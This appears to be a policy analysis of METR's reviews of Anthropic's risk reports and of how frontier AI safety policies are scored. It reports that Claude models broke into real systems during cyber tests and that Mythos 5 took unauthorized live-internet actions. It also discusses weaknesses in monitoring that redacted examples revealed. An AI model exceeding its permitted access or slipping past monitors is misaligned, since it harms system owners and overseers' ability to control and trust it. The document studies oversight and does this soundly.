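*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version of the report, not on interviews, raw test data or records of what the models had done. The reviewers, who called their work "relatively lightweight", checked whether Anthropic's argument held up but could not verify the facts behind it. The review appeared about nine weeks after the public report.

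METR had used more material for some earlier reviews. For a pilot described in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic provided drafts with and without redactions, answered questions in writing and let METR interview staff. When METR (2026) reviewed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it had an unredacted report that included five passages left out of the public text, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

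The reviewers' best guess in October was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They gave much less weight to safeguards or to Anthropic's efforts to train good behavior, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Anthropic's policy allows this kind of argument. Under the policy, a safety case can rely heavily on a model's limited abilities while the danger is only just plausible, but will need more evidence about monitoring and behavior as the danger becomes harder to rule out. Limited abilities are reassuring only until the next big improvement. If that comes before the other evidence is ready, Anthropic may have a model that it cannot show to be safe.

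Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is probably their most serious criticism, because if Anthropic might have given the same rating to a much more dangerous model, the rating is weak evidence of safety.

METR had reached a similar conclusion in May, when it reviewed the part on automated research in Anthropic's first risk report. Anthropic had asked its staff whether Opus 4.6 could do research on its own. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, that the answers were not detailed enough and that people are poor at judging such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

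On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed only because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a whole field of research, suggested that the model could not do this. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, but much of the evidence for it had to come from outside the company.

### What the public version left out

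The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had removed from the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could state this conclusion but not give the examples, so readers can't tell whether the monitoring misses slightly more than the public report suggests or several times as much.

Anthropic may have had a good reason for withholding the examples. A description of what monitoring fails to catch could help someone evade it, and might end up in the training data of later models. But the company could have published an overall failure rate without describing any particular failure.

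The reports on automated research differed in a similar way. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, but it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

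The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. But under the policy, a model can count as highly capable if the pace of AI progress doubles, and 1.97 is far too close to 2 to rule out a doubling. Readers of the public report could not have known how close to doubling Anthropic thought the pace was.

In both cases, the full text was less reassuring than the public one, but this doesn't mean every redaction hides bad news. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says that, apart from exceptions it identifies, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers who see only a redacted report should check whether an outside reviewer has made such a statement. Without one, it is safer to treat the company's rating as more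 uncertain than it looks.

A company can also discover problems while preparing material for outsiders. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting material for METR, it found records that the search had missed. These showed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Nobody had identified this break-in when METR reviewed the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 in March. After discovering this break-in, Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

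### More access, more redactions

On November 5, METR published a much more thorough assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and reviewed the corresponding part of the August report alongside it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The table compares it with the October review.

| | October 20 | November 5 |
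|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misaligned models | Automated AI research |
| Material | Internal risk report | Internal risk report and data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use |
| Interviews | None | About 15 |
| Time | A "relatively lightweight" review | Equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff over eleven weeks |
| Anthropic's rights | Could veto the review or redact any part | Could redact information that was not public |
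| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| View of the risk | Low, mainly because of limited capabilities | Low, but an early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the rate of progress may or may not have doubled. With other reasonable methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but considered this very uncertain.

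METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public risk report had given readers little reason to expect this.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is partly commercial, but it is also about safety if faster competitors would make the race more dangerous. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see what kind of evidence is missing.

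A reviewer with more access also learns more information that it cannot publish. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that outside investigators should still publish as much of their evidence as possible. She says companies mostly learn about one another's safety methods from public documents, so publishing only a verdict does not help them improve. She adds that scientists outside the companies need the evidence to help set standards, and that if evaluators publish only their conclusions, nobody can tell a careful evaluator from one that is friendly to the company.

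Her last argument also applies to METR. If Anthropic removes most of the important evidence, the public has to trust METR's judgment instead of the company's. That is an improvement, because METR does not profit from a release, but the value of its judgment still depends on how independent it is.

### How independent is METR?

Anthropic did not pay METR for the November assessment but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data. METR therefore has no fee to lose, but it needs Anthropic's permission to continue its work and might worry that it would lose access if its criticism were very harsh.

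Anthropic's right to veto the October review was a bigger limitation. The policy would not have allowed a veto in a compulsory review, where only confidential information may be withheld. Anthropic did not use the veto, and METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments but kept all its conclusions. Still, a reviewer who knows the company can block publication may write more cautiously from the start. If Anthropic had blocked the review, readers would probably never have heard of it.

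The terms have since improved. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff now have almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto their risk analyses. In November, Anthropic could still redact confidential material, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether this affected the findings.

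Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw. Anthropic's rule on reviewers covers family, romantic partners and housemates, but not close friends, and does not mention past relationships.

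Some of these ties are hard to avoid, because few people know how to evaluate frontier models and many of them know one another. METR's reviews are also evidence that it will criticize Anthropic in public. The stronger objection is that METR has no authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank cannot send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic can, as Gyges points out, withdraw whatever authority it gives METR.

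METR could not have stopped the release of Mythos 5, because its review came out in October, 133 days after Anthropic gave the model to selected partners on June 9. Anthropic's policy requires a discussion of any significantly more capable model it releases between reports, but the company writes that discussion itself.

### How testing before release differs

The UK AI Security Institute often tests models before public release, when developers can still fix the problems the institute finds. OpenAI fixed such problems in ChatGPT Agent, but Anthropic released Fable 5 even though the institute had made progress toward a universal jailbreak. Like METR, the institute relied on the developer to act on its findings.

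The institute can also attack a model directly to find out what it can do and how well its filters work, without relying on the developer's account. But outside tests reveal little about whether the developer's monitoring of its staff and models works. METR's October review covered that monitoring, but relied only on what Anthropic had written. A good release decision needs both kinds of evidence, ideally before the model is in use.

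Direct testing can reveal behavior that METR could not have discovered by reading a report, but it can also cause trouble. On August 4, the institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed this incident and the company's own to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions.

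### Anthropic's response and later changes

Five days before the October review, Anthropic announced the closer access for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It argued that it cannot publish information that would help malicious users or competitors, so evaluators should examine that information and publish evidence and conclusions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

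This answers the complaint that the October reviewers had seen too little, but not their doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Resolving that doubt would take better tests and monitoring.

Anthropic has changed its reports during earlier reviews. In March and May, METR reviewed both the original text and a revised version that it expected Anthropic to publish. After the May revisions, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

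There is no public sign that the October review changed a release. On November 30, Anthropic delayed training its next model to improve security and alignment. The delay is consistent with METR's criticism, but Amodei did not present it as a response. Under the policy, the next risk report is due by mid-February 2027. METR's staff should be able to compare the report's description of monitoring with Anthropic's systems, which the October reviewers could not do.

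## What the cases share and where they differ

Three of the nine cases are laws, codes or proposals. The other six concern what companies, governments and reviewers did about particular models and promises.

| Case | Condition beforehand, and who set it | Who decides | Could an outsider block? | Published | Not published | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Risks must be acceptable; experts wrote the rule, companies set the tiers | The company | Only the Commission, after release | Summaries, where necessary | Full reports, which the AI Office receives | Drafters dropped the wording on outside authorization |
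| Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent | Each company's capability thresholds | The company | No | System cards | Some details of security | Released with stronger safeguards as a precaution |
| Anthropic's commitment to pause | Anthropic's promise to stop if safeguards fell behind | Anthropic | No | The new policy and the reasons for it | A full list of the changes | Withdrawn before it had required a pause |
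| Claude Mythos Preview | None for cyberattacks | Anthropic | No | System card | Unfixed flaws, some evidence on research speed | Selected partners only; public successor after nine weeks |
| gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro | OpenAI's High threshold; Moonshot's comparison with closed models | The company | No | Weights and test results | OpenAI's retrained models | Permanent release |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | None published by the government | Commerce Department; OpenAI, at the government's request | Yes | The companies' accounts | The government's tests and criteria | Fable 5 suspended, GPT-5.6 limited, both later restored or released |
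| Proposed US laws | Differs by bill; Congress would set it | The company, subject to a regulator or court | Yes, under most | Bills and drafts | Anthropic's draft, until it leaked | None has passed |
| California and New York | Each company's own framework, which the law makes binding | The company | No | Frameworks and release reports | Trade secrets, summaries on internal use | California's law is in force; New York's starts in January 2027 |
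| METR's review | Anthropic's rules on risk reports | Anthropic | No | METR's conclusions | Examples of weak monitoring | No known effect on a release |

### What determined the outcomes

An advance condition clearly shaped two of the releases. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards because its policy required them whenever it could not rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI published gpt-oss after testing it against a threshold it had already defined. ChatGPT Agent is a mixed case because OpenAI had a threshold but no rule for when it was unclear whether a model had reached it.

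Companies decided most of the other cases by their own judgment. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although its policy would have allowed a full release, and it paused training in 2026 after dropping its promise to pause. Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models, but it is unclear whether it chose that test before seeing the results. Government pressure determined what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

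None of the published conditions kept a model off the market. Models were restricted only when a company or the government made a new judgment about them. The conditions still helped get safeguards ready, as Anthropic's early work on ASL-3 showed.

### Precision, interests, reversibility and reasons

Outsiders can hold a company to a condition only if they can tell when the company has broken it. Anthropic published numerical limits alongside its virology results, so readers could see that Claude Sonnet 4 had exceeded them and still received the weaker safeguards. The EU Code lets companies define "acceptable" risk themselves, which makes that standard much harder to break. But precise promises constrain a company more, which gives it a reason to change them, as Anthropic did with its security standard and its commitment to pause.

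In every case where a company made the decision, it stood to gain from releasing the model, but companies did not always choose release, as the Mythos Preview case shows. The government and METR did not profit from sales, but the government was in conflict with Anthropic, and METR depended on the company for access.

Only the open-weight releases were irreversible, yet no outsider had the power to stop them. The US government intervened over hosted models, where mistakes were easiest to correct.

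Outsiders could most easily check the reasons for the decisions on gpt-oss and Opus 4, because the companies described their tests and reported the scores. The reasons were hardest to check for Fable 5, because the government published neither its order nor its evidence. For METR's review, outsiders had to rely on METR's judgment of examples that Anthropic withheld.

### How researchers score the policies

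Several groups have compared many more developers than these cases cover. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies for the nonprofit SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "may consider".

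Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on each point would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for describing how they make go/no-go decisions, but all twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. None set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of jailbreak attempts that may succeed. Most policies therefore explain who decides much better than what would lead the company to decide against release.

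In December 2025, METR made a simpler comparison of the same twelve companies, recording whether each policy contained a given element. Nine of the policies gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Six policies had both, and only Cohere's had neither. The table shows METR's findings beside SaferAI's scores for eight of the companies.

| Company | Halts deployment (METR) | Halts development (METR) | Strength of halting commitment (SaferAI) | External audit (SaferAI) |
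|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 50% | 75% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | 50% | 10% |
| xAI | Yes | No | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 25% or less | 10% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | 25% or less | 10% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | 25% or less | 90% |
| Cohere | No | No | 25% or less | 25% |

The halting commitments look weaker in SaferAI's scores because Stelling and colleagues also judged how firm they were. OpenAI did not say whether it would also withdraw a model already in use. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system. Reviewers interpret Microsoft's policy differently. METR counts it as having both kinds of halting condition, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) summarizes the consequence of a high or critical rating as further review and safeguards.

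The studies also differ in how they assess outside oversight. METR found some accountability provision in all twelve policies, but that category includes internal oversight. SaferAI assessed external audits separately. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, promised an annual audit. Anthropic's reviewers would check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether its safeguards worked. No company promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. A company's executives usually make the final decision, whatever auditors find.

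### Why the rankings disagree

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than policies. In July, seven experts graded nine companies on evidence in six areas, including testing, governance and harm already done. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. Five of the nine had published safety frameworks, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not. The reviewers found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

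Stelling and colleagues scored Meta one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind because Meta's policy had more explicit commitments on modeling threats and monitoring models after release. The Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. Its index also gives credit for safety research and testing, which SaferAI deliberately left out. When the institute's experts graded only the frameworks, the gap shrank, with Google DeepMind getting a C and Meta a C-.

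A company's grade can also rise after it drops an important commitment, so a good grade does not show that the company has firmly promised to stop. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, gave Anthropic a C+ for its safety framework. By the following July, Anthropic had withdrawn its commitment to pause, which one reviewer thought had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but its framework grade had risen to a B-. Reviewers choose their own weights, the panel had gained a member, and the experts valued Anthropic's detailed thresholds and provisions for outside review.

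SaferAI has a possible conflict of interest too, which it discloses. It helped write G42's policy, which came third in its ranking.

### Policies that change after scoring

SaferAI scored the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the commitment to pause. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) shows how quickly such scores can become outdated. Zhu traced each commitment through successive versions of seven developers' policies. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document or a nonbinding section.

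The 75% figure makes the trend look somewhat worse than it was, because it excludes 173 new commitments that Zhu counted separately. If they are included, weakening accounts for just under half of all changes. Zhu also counted changes that went in both directions as weakening, but leaving those out lowers the 75% only to 70%.

When developers published an account of a revision, they did not specifically identify 64% of the material changes. For 30%, they did not even vaguely mention the general subject. Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped the commitment to pause, but did not mention 27 of that revision's 86 material changes even in general terms. OpenAI's first policy had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes did not mention this.

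Language models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and only Zhu checked the results by hand. The models often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly, so the direction of the changes is better established than the exact share that companies didn't announce.

### Written promises and actual conduct

Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they had written down certain processes, not on how good those processes were. A policy could therefore score well and still fail in practice, for example if it set a clear threshold that was far too high to catch a dangerous model. A careful company that published little would score badly.

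Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI adopted a rule in August 2025 against deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. The rule was one of the most precise conditions any company had published, but a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

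Google's policy called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. In February 2026, its updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said its tests of the older model applied, then said it had run additional ones. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, which campaigns on such violations, and the companies might describe these events differently. But a study of policy documents alone could not have found either problem.

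Companies' conduct is hard to score from public information. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024 about their promises to the US government. The average score was 53% overall but only 17% on protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. Some of the eleven may have had good security that they preferred not to describe, and others did not mainly develop models. Without evidence from inside the companies, a study cannot distinguish poor security from secrecy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products.

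### What nine prominent cases cannot show

The cases became prominent because a company announced something unusual, a government intervened or critics objected, so they cannot show how often release decisions go well or badly. Anthropic is central to five of them, partly because it publishes more than most of its competitors, which gives critics more to examine.

This selection matters most for the finding that no advance condition kept a model off the market. Suppose a company tests ten models, and three fail its conditions. It retrains two and abandons the third before announcing any of them. The public sees nine releases and no refusals, although the conditions worked three times. Companies can also delay a model for safety reasons without saying so, or blame safety for a delay that had a commercial cause.

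Decisions about internal use are even harder for outsiders to see. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use. OpenAI said some of this testing had finished only after a period of broad use by its staff.

Developers that publish little are largely missing from the evidence. None of these studies scored Moonshot, although it released one of the most capable open-weight models of 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba are in the institute's index, but neither has published a framework that researchers could compare with its decisions. These developers may not follow the practices that seem typical of Anthropic and OpenAI.

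New reporting rules will fill only some of these gaps. The EU's AI Office may never hear about a model that a company abandoned before release, and the summaries on internal use that California requires go to state officials, not to the public.
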